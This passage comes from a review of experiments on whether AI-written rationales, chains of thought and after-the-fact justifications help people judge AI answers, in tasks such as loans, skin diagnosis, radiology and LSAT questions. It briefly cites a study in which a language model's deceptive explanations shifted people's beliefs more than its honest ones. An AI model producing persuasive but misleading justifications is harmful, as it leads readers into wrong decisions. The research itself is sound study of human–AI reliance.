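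The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw the full chain of thought, a summary of it by GPT-4o mini, or an argument for the answer that another model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. There were 25 people in each group. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

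| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and arguments written after the answer persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this only weakly. The chain of thought did not change how often participants accepted wrong answers, and the summary lowered it slightly. The argument written after the answer raised it by about 4 percentage points, which could well be chance, compared with a rise of about 14 points for right answers. False trust was lower with every explanation than without one. The participants apparently knew enough science to make some use of the explanations.

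What the explanations failed to do was protect people. With every version in the table, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers. (Another group, who read arguments both for and against the answer, accepted 46.9%.)

The ratings of helpfulness are more worrying, because readers evidently take a text that reads well to be an honest report. Participants found 83.0% of the arguments DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet DeepSeek V3 had played no part in producing the answers and could only argue for them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers similarly found summaries and after-the-fact explanations easier to follow than DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought, and judged them more faithful.

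When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Helpful reasoning could have led people to accept the answer, or they could have approved of the reasoning because they already believed the answer, as people are likely to do. But if confusing reasoning made people suspicious, their suspicion was often justified, so polishing the text without improving the answers would remove a useful warning.

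A much larger experiment found higher trust without better performance. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI chat window beside them. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI got five of the ten right. Participants then estimated how many they had solved correctly and rated their trust.

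| | Answer only | Answer with summary of reasoning | Full reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |

The first two columns are the fairest comparison because they used the same model. The summary raised trust by about a fifth of a point but did not change the number of correct solutions. Even this comparison is flawed, because people who saw reasoning had to rate its usefulness after every problem, which may have affected how they rated their trust at the end.

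People who saw the full reasoning did worse, but the reasoning may not have caused this. GPT-5's full chain of thought is hidden, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They also hid its answer behind a button to make people read the reasoning first. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but participants could ask them anything, and the smaller model may have given worse replies. Some people may also have answered the problems without pressing the button.

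All three groups thought they had done much better than they had, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their scores. The group with full reasoning overestimated the most, by 2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for the group that saw only answers. In the analysis by Fernandes and colleagues, how pleasant people found the system mediated the link between seeing the reasoning and overestimating, but their trust in it did not. The researchers suggest that people mistake the ease of reading fluent text for understanding the problem.

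### What kind of text people trust

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found that people trusted a language model's explanation less than a sentence copied from the source, which suggests that trust depends on more than fluency. Their 136 participants read short passages and judged whether an AI's answers to questions about them were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw an explanation by ChatGPT, some saw one by another person, and some saw only the sentence from the passage that supported the answer. Pafla and colleagues told everyone that the AI had produced all the material.

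Participants trusted the copied sentences more than ChatGPT's explanations, the only reliable difference in trust between the kinds of text. A copied sentence adds no commentary, but the reader can find it in the passage and check whether it answers the question. People also tend to give this kind of explanation themselves. Pafla and colleagues collected written explanations for the experiment, and 60 of the 82 they classified did little more than copy or paraphrase the passage.

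Other groups saw the passage with important words highlighted. People found human-made highlights more helpful than those computed by two attribution methods, but their trust did not differ reliably. Pafla and colleagues used different questions for the text groups and the highlighting groups, so the experiment can't show whether text or highlighting leads to more trust. Each group had only about 15 people.

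Participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations judged its answers more accurately. Integrated gradients, one of the two attribution methods, was rated lowest for helpfulness and trust, but the people who used it were the most accurate. These differences in accuracy between kinds of explanation could be due to chance, but they fit the overall pattern. Pafla and colleagues call this the dilemma of AI errors, in which a good explanation for a wrong answer makes people do worse.

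The dilemma depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. A suspicious reader has a large advantage when half of the answers are wrong, but if 95% had been right, the same suspicion would have led people to reject many good answers. Half of the answers were also wrong in Palod's and Fernandes's experiments, so none of the three can show whether the extra trust would be excessive for a model that is usually right.

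People can exploit trust in rationales to mislead others. Danry and colleagues found that a language model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about news and trivia more than its honest ones did (*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, 2025).

Rationales can also lower trust when the prediction is wrong. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write rationales for another model's answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. Each rationale had to support the chosen answer and refute the others, so when the chosen answer was wrong, GPT-3.5 had to argue against the correct one. In a preliminary study, these rationales eroded people's trust in the rationales. Mishra and colleagues then had a language model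 review each answer before a rationale was written, which caught up to 58% of the wrong answers on common sense and 71% on science.

The most likely reason for the difference is that people can spot a wrong answer to a common-sense question. Mishra and colleagues cite research on automation that found trust fell when a system made errors its users could easily recognise. An argument for an obviously wrong answer gives the reader a second reason to doubt the system. But Palod's participants could rarely check the physics and had little except the argument by which to judge the answer.

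A loan officer is usually in the second position. She can recognise some errors, such as a reference to a job the applicant never had, but she can't look up whether a risk of 55% is right. She learns of her mistakes slowly, because a borrower may take years to default, and if a persuasive rationale leads her to refuse someone who would have repaid, she will probably never find out.

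## Whether decisions improve, and for whom

Clinicians accepted more of an AI system's advice on blood transfusions when it came with a clinical explanation, but accepting more advice improves decisions only if the advice is right. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need cases with known answers, so they can compare how often people are right with and without the explanation. Most such experiments have tested attributions and other older kinds of explanation, and their results provide a baseline that rationales would have to beat.

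### What explanations add to a bare prediction

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined results from only nine articles, giving more weight to the more precise experiments. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation did slightly better than people who saw the prediction alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

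Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tripled the number of articles to 27. Different experiments score people on different scales, so Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average score in one group − average score in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The table shows the combined results.

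| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only experiments with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only experiments with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

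Haag's analysis covers only tasks in which people choose between fixed options. Its results imply that if loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a prediction with an explanation would raise their accuracy by about 5 points over working unaided, but only about 1 of those points would come from the explanation. Based on the soundest experiments alone, the explanation would add half a point, which is not reliably different from zero. The data don't show that attributions did better or worse than examples of similar cases or counterfactuals. Haag grouped explanations by content, not format, so the analysis doesn't separate text from charts.

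Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two, and that explanations didn't change this. The combination did better than either alone where the people were better than the AI to begin with.

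### Why following the model more may not help

Rationales often make people follow a model more, and with a good model one might expect that to improve their decisions. Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each loan and is right 70% of the time. These invented figures show how often officers follow it with and without a rationale:

| | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
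| Right recommendations followed | 85% | 88% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 70% | 77% |
| All recommendations followed | 80.5% | 84.7% |
| Correct decisions | 68.5% | 68.5% |

There are only two options, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the correct decision. Her accuracy is therefore

accuracy = 0.7 × (share of right recommendations followed) + 0.3 × (1 − share of wrong recommendations followed)

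The officers decide correctly 68.5% of the time both without the rationale (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.685) and with it (0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.23 = 0.685). With the rationale, they follow 88% of the right recommendations instead of 85%, which adds 2.1 points to their accuracy because 70% of all recommendations are right. They also follow 77% of the wrong ones instead of 70%, which subtracts 2.1 points because the other 30% are wrong.

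If a model is right with probability *p*, relying on it more improves users' accuracy only if the rise in reliance on wrong recommendations is less than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times the rise in reliance on right ones. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the limit is 2.3 times. At 95% it is 19 times, so almost any text that makes people follow the model more often would improve their accuracy, even if the text contained no useful information. At 50%, the text would have to increase reliance more when the model is right than when it is wrong.

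Both groups of officers would have done better by following every recommendation, which would have given them 70% accuracy. For every 100 recommendations, the officers without a rationale rejected 10.5 right ones and 9 wrong ones. To beat the model, officers would have to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, and an explanation can help with that only if it makes the wrong ones look different from the right ones.

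### More reliance, the same accuracy

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found much the same pattern in an experiment with 320 people. Half judged whether people in US census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of the person's details and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Three of the four groups also saw a reason written by GPT-4o. The prompts asked for neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. The reason appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping it.

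The four groups did not differ reliably in accuracy, but people who saw the neutral text followed GPT-4o more often than people who saw only its prediction. The persuasive text had a similar but less certain effect, and people relied on GPT-4o somewhat less when the text was extremely persuasive. Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Perhaps people found the strongest version too pushy to believe.

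A further analysis, not planned in advance, suggests why accuracy stayed the same. People who saw only predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. With text, people followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. By the arithmetic above, if both rates had risen by 5 points, accuracy would have risen by only 2 points for a model that is right 70% of the time. An experiment of this size could easily miss a 2-point gain, so a small benefit remains possible, but it would probably have detected a large one.

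On the cases they saw, 30% of people with the prediction alone did better than GPT-4o, compared with 31% of those with neutral text and 23% to 24% of those with either kind of persuasive text, though these differences could be chance. The extremely persuasive text also slowed people down. Marusich and colleagues generated texts with newer models too. They judged these texts similar enough not to expect very different results, but haven't tested them on people.

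Lane, Boussioux and their colleagues studied people screening the 48 entries to a 2024 global health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, which holds contests for ideas on social problems. The screeners, 72 experts and 156 others, made 3,002 decisions to pass or fail an entry. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with GPT-4's reasons.

The reported results changed between 2024 and 2025. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, the 2024 version reported that screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding reasons to the AI's recommendations made people follow them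 more often but did not improve their decisions. There were also signs that the reasons led people to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries.

The newest version is less favourable to rationales. The abstract for a November 2026 talk in the TECHNIS seminar series reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, as measured against an independent expert benchmark. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes the rest of the finding, that "narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance". This suggests that the reasons cancelled the benefit of the recommendation.

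This result should be read with caution, because a reliable improvement in one group and no reliable improvement in another don't establish a reliable difference between the two. Nobody knows for certain which entries deserved to pass, so "better" here means closer to other experts' judgments. Still, both the 2025 and 2026 versions report that the reasons increased compliance without making decisions better than a bare recommendation did. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to ordinary office work, where someone goes through a pile of applications and has to reject most of the weak ones.

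### Lay people and doctors

The effect of a rationale may depend on how much its reader already knows. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on members of the public and primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

The 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the spot on the skin was melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone saw an image classifier's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same label, or a text by GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images. GPT-4V gave reasons for a prediction it had not made, so its text was a justification in the sense used earlier. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to people's accuracy.

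| | Prediction alone | Heat map | Similar images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (10 images) | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong (2 images) | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Text gave the largest improvement overall, but it also did the most damage when the AI was wrong, and the overall result depends on the mix. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the text would have lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points and the prediction alone would have lowered it by 3.0. (The overall differences between the four versions were not statistically significant, but the extra harm from text on the wrong cases, compared with the prediction alone, was.)

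GPT-4V seldom invented features that weren't in the photograph, but it could produce an argument for either answer. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a real warning sign of melanoma and was more or less true of the mole. A reader with no medical training couldn't tell how much weight to give it. Three dermatologists had rated all the explanations. When the AI was right, people did better with text than with heat maps or similar images, even where the dermatologists had rated the explanations poorly.

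The 153 physicians had a much harder task because they had to name the disease themselves, from hundreds of possibilities. They could give up to three answers. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by about 21.5 percentage points on average. The prediction alone raised it by 25.8 points and the text by 17.7, the smallest improvement of the four, though the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

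When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any version. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Xu tells Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert can use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

This is plausible, but accuracy is a poor test of it. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose, and one who swaps a wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis has been misled without any change in score. Members of the public were right about 70% of the time before they saw any advice, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more.

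A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they never got a case right when the AI got it wrong. Students were more likely than physicians to meet this definition, as were people who knew less about skin disease. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill, since a better diagnostician is more likely to get at least one of those cases right even without being more sceptical of the AI. Counting how often each group switched to the AI's wrong answer would have been more informative.

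The physicians' protection also seems to have depended on their making a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice. In the half of sessions where participants saw the advice first, the share of physicians with the text who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. The order made no reliable difference to final accuracy.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Text explanations did much better in a study of specialists working in their own field. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis. One group had no support. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4, either as a short answer,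 as a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or as a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

| | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

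The ranges include cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, the table counts only GPT-4's first suggestion, although the full list included the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases.

The step-by-step group beat the group with no support by 12.2 points (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and the short-answer group by 7.2 (0.3 to 14.2). Neither of the other formats was reliably better than no support. The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason with the diagnosis, while the step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words. The 7.2-point difference is therefore more between a full argument and a short one than between text and no text.

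Part of the gain could come from better advice rather than better explanation. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step and 15 when asked for a short answer. One case can change accuracy by at most 5 points. Suppose the two sets of advice differed in only one case, and that 90% of radiologists would get it right with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. The better advice on that case would then add 3 points, about 40% of the 7.2-point gain.

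Spitzer and colleagues first adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The radiologists' odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with short answers. The researchers then looked only at cases where GPT-4 had been equally right, or equally wrong, in all three formats. In those cases, the radiologists got 77.6% right with no support, 89.6% with short answers, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 95.8% with the list of five. In this second analysis, the step-by-step format no longer had a statistically significant effect.

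The researchers object, fairly, that this second comparison excludes the cases where support made the largest difference. But the list of five did best in it, although it trailed the step-by-step format by 9.7 points over all 20 cases. Much of that gap therefore probably comes from cases where GPT-4's advice itself was better in one format than in the other. More accurate advice seems to explain a good part of the benefit of step-by-step reasons, though the first analysis suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

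Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected its wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw short answers. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, and it may have done so compared with the list of five. The advantage of reasoning over short answers seems to come from GPT-4 being right more often and from radiologists believing it more readily when it was right. Radiologists could also have done better by accepting GPT-4's diagnoses more often, since GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

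Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and the researchers didn't measure their skill beforehand, so one group may have been more skilled. The lead over short answers also shrank to 2.5 points when the researchers adjusted for the time people took and the length of the advice and the answers. That adjustment is probably too severe, because a step-by-step argument is necessarily longer than a short answer.

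### Visual puzzles and logical arguments

Text explanations may suit some tasks better than others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested them on visual puzzles and logical reasoning. The participants were science and engineering students paid for each correct answer.

In the visual puzzles, students work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and pick the missing shape. In a first experiment, 27 students got 37.0% right working alone, then 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But their confidence stayed at about 3.6 out of 5 when they saw the answer, and rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

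The second experiment gave 100 students different kinds of help with ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Students with no help got 24.6% right. Those with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no kind of help was reliably better than the AI's answer alone. Students who had the text followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. This was the lowest correction rate of any group, though the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. The first version of the paper made much more of this result. It was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and the authors toned down its claims in August 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

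Similarly, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, found that adding text written by GPT-4o to heat maps made people more confident but no more accurate overall at identifying dog breeds. Participants also accepted more of the wrong predictions.

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which tested logical reasoning, had the opposite result. In it, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right. The table leaves out a group that saw probabilities.

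| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is the best result for rationales in any of these experiments. The students with ChatGPT-5's text followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they beat the 60% they would have got by copying its answers. They couldn't have done this just by following the model more often, so the text must have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, or at least solve the problem.

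But the result may be less solid than it looks. Each group had only 20 students, and those who saw just the answer did surprisingly badly. They rejected more than a third of the right answers and scored 11.5 points below ChatGPT-5. Fernandes and colleagues used the same kind of question in a much larger experiment, where a summary of GPT-5's reasoning did not help people. People in that experiment could ask the AI whatever they liked, so those shown only the answer could have asked for reasons too. This may explain the conflict, but given the difference in sample size, it would be rash to prefer the smaller experiment.

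The experiments by Cohen and colleagues also don't show that the visual task caused the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained the puzzles, was an older model than ChatGPT-5, and the researchers sometimes had to tell it how many shapes there were because it couldn't count them reliably. Poor explanations would be unhelpful in any task. Cohen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model or the quality of its explanations.

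### Whether rationales help when the reader can check them

Perhaps a rationale improves decisions when the reader can check it and otherwise only persuades, which would explain many of these results. A reader can check an LSAT argument using only what is on the page, but the members of the public in the skin experiment had nothing to check the rationale against.

The visual puzzles don't fit this idea well, because everything needed to check an explanation was also on the page. If the text says that each row adds a triangle, anyone can check the rows. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes takes effort, so the idea probably has to consider how easily people can check a rationale, not only whether they could in principle.

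What readers can check also matters. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, they could compare every fact in the text with the table beside it. GPT-4o might generate a rationale that a student would pass because she had never failed a class and studied for five to ten hours a week. The reader could confirm both facts in seconds but still not know whether she passed, because some students like her fail. When a prediction about an uncertain outcome is wrong, its rationale may contain no mistake to find, whereas an argument for a wrong LSAT answer must contain one.

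Attributions can also help people check a prediction. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave heat maps to experts doing tasks from their own work. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heat maps was a fifth of the rate with predictions alone. An expert can look at the highlighted spot and judge, without any text, whether something is wrong with it.

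People might also learn when to believe an explanation if they find out how each case ended. Berger and colleagues checked which of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people had explanations but not this feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, the combination did better by 0.30, though that could be chance. This contrast is fairly strong evidence that feedback matters, but no study varied the feedback itself, and only 24 of the 370 results came from groups with both explanations and feedback.

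Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it had been correct, and the text still didn't improve their accuracy. Twenty-six cases, including practice, may have been too few to learn from. Or GPT-4o's reasons may have sounded much the same whether it was right or wrong, leaving participants nothing to learn.

So the evidence leans towards the checking idea but doesn't establish it, because most of the favourable comparisons are between different tasks, people or models. A proper test would give the same rationales to similar people and vary only how easily they could check them. For instance, half the members of the public in the skin experiment could take a short course on recognising melanoma.

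A loan officer is in a similar position to the people predicting students' results. She can confirm that the applicant has missed payments and is new in the job, but she can't tell whether the applicant will default. On this evidence, a rationale that only supports the model's prediction is unlikely to improve her decisions unless it leads her to follow a model that predicts defaults better than she does.

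Unlike those people, though, she may have information that isn't in the model. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. In one experiment, explanations improved their decisions when they complemented what the lenders privately knew, although the lenders underestimated the explanations' value. (People were also more likely to override the AI's most profitable recommendation when they learned from an explanation that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers.) An officer who knows that the applicant's new job is a promotion also has private knowledge, and a rationale can help her adjust the estimate if it correctly reports how much the short time in the job added to it.

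## Rationales designed to make readers check a prediction

A rationale that only argues for a prediction gives a loan officer little reason to look for mistakes. Researchers have tried adding reasons against the prediction, showing the model's uncertainty separately, making people decide before they see the model's advice, and letting them ask questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides such remedies into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is.

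### Reasons for and against

Readers of a one-sided rationale have to think of the objections themselves. In the false-trust experiment with exam problems, Palod and colleagues gave one group of 25 people two explanations written by DeepSeek V3, one on why the AI's answer might be correct and one on why it might be incorrect, each up to 250 words long.

This group accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this kind of explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Summaries of the reasoning also improved both rates, though by less, and people who read the full chain of thought judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same share as this group. This group's improvement on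 wrong answers amounts to about seven judgements in nearly a hundred, and Palod and colleagues report no significance test.

Readers found the two-sided text helpful 72.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument. But when they found it helpful, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly, more than with any other text they found helpful. It seemed to help most with problems that people thought they might solve given more time, where accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 47.4% with the answer alone. People who said they already knew the answer did worse with it, though there were few such cases. The text could be twice as long as the one-sided argument, but Palod and colleagues don't report how long people took to read it.

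Their published example shows a weakness in the method. The AI had solved an integral correctly, so DeepSeek V3 had no error to point out. It listed possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong, none of which it found in the solution. A reader who sees such a list beside every answer will soon learn to skip it.

For the loan, the objections can be more specific:

> The reasons to expect default are that the applicant has missed payments and is new in the job. The estimate is 55%, but it would be 17.5% if the applicant had a clean record, or 25% if they had been in the job longer. The reasons to doubt the estimate are that the model has no information on how many payments the applicant missed, how long ago they were missed, or whether the new job is a promotion.

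Both features count against this applicant, so the scores alone give the officer no reason to question the prediction. The doubts come from information the model didn't have, and the officer could resolve them with a phone call.

Palod and colleagues call their two-sided texts contrastive, but the word more often describes an answer to "Why this rather than that?", the kind of question Miller discusses. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested such answers for programs that choose actions from stated beliefs and goals. The answers were shorter than full explanations, and some evidence suggested that people preferred them and trusted the system more. However, giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

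### Uncertainty before the text

A language model can write an equally confident paragraph about a prediction that is very likely to be right and one that is little better than a guess. Marusich and colleagues note that a text's persuasiveness can vary independently of the model's confidence. They also cite work from 2024 in which people made better decisions when they saw a measure of the model's uncertainty than when they saw its prediction alone.

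Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 50%, and that 22 of the 40 past applicants with missed payments and a new job defaulted. The officer could see this first:

> The estimated chance of default is 55% and the cut-off is 50%, so this is a close case. The training data included only 40 applicants like this one, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

The reasons would follow in a separate box:

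> The missed payments and the short time in the job both raise the estimate. It would be 17.5% without the missed payments, or 25% if the time in the job were longer.

The 55% already reflects uncertainty about whether this applicant will default. The range also shows the officer how far to trust the 55% itself, which they couldn't have known without it.

Cohen and colleagues tested a similar display, which showed some students the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer instead of a text. They also calculated what would have happened under *selective automation*, a rule that takes the AI's answer when its top probability exceeds the second-highest by more than 10 percentage points and otherwise keeps the student's answer.

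| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, selective automation | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students given probabilities corrected more than twice as many wrong answers as students given text, though the differences between the groups weren't quite statistically significant. The comparison also isn't fully direct, because the probabilities came from a specialised image network and the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the puzzles were chosen separately for each.

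Selective automation did best, but no group of students used it. Cohen and colleagues applied the rule afterwards to the answers of the 20 students who had seen probabilities. The rule corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than those students had, but it did better overall because it accepted correct AI answers that they had rejected. It therefore works more by taking easy cases away from people than by making them check.

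On the logic questions, students did about as well with the answer alone (48.5%) as when they also saw probabilities. This is probably because these probabilities were less informative than the image network's, which were often spread over several answers. For the logic questions, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 how confident it was, and it often gave very high figures for wrong answers. A bank should therefore compare its model's stated uncertainty with past outcomes before showing it to anyone.

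Students' clarity ratings followed the same pattern. On the puzzles, they rated the probabilities 4.42 out of 5 and the text 3.50. On the logic questions, they rated the text 4.40 and the probabilities 3.74.

No group saw both probabilities and text, so the experiment can't show whether a warning protects people from a persuasive paragraph. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to testing this. They had 400 people answer LSAT questions and estimate quantities in pictures, read a language model's advice, and answer again. The advice had its uncertain parts highlighted, included a disclaimer, or left the answer implicit. These versions reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also became warier of good advice. In some settings, people grew more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

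### Deciding before seeing the advice

An officer who sees a prediction of 55% first may look only for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step designed to stop people from accepting a prediction too quickly. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions with figures for carbohydrate and flavour.

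Some people saw the AI's advice immediately, and some of them also saw a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice. The table combines these three forcing designs, which didn't differ reliably from one another.

| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
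| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance considerably, but they still did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point improvement on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. People must have lost most of that gain by rejecting good advice.

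People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits went mostly to people who said they enjoy hard thinking, and they were also the ones who disliked the forcing designs.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

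Tests with text written by language models haven't shown better decisions either. In the skin-disease experiment, physicians who had the text deferred less to the AI when they diagnosed first, but they weren't reliably more accurate. Students also answered first in the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues. When a student's first answer differed from the AI's and the AI was wrong, the share of correct student answers was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

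In that experiment, the students least confident in their initial answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, while the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. Committing to an answer first may therefore help an officer with good grounds for her view keep it, but it could equally make a stubborn officer ignore a correct warning.

### Asking follow-up questions

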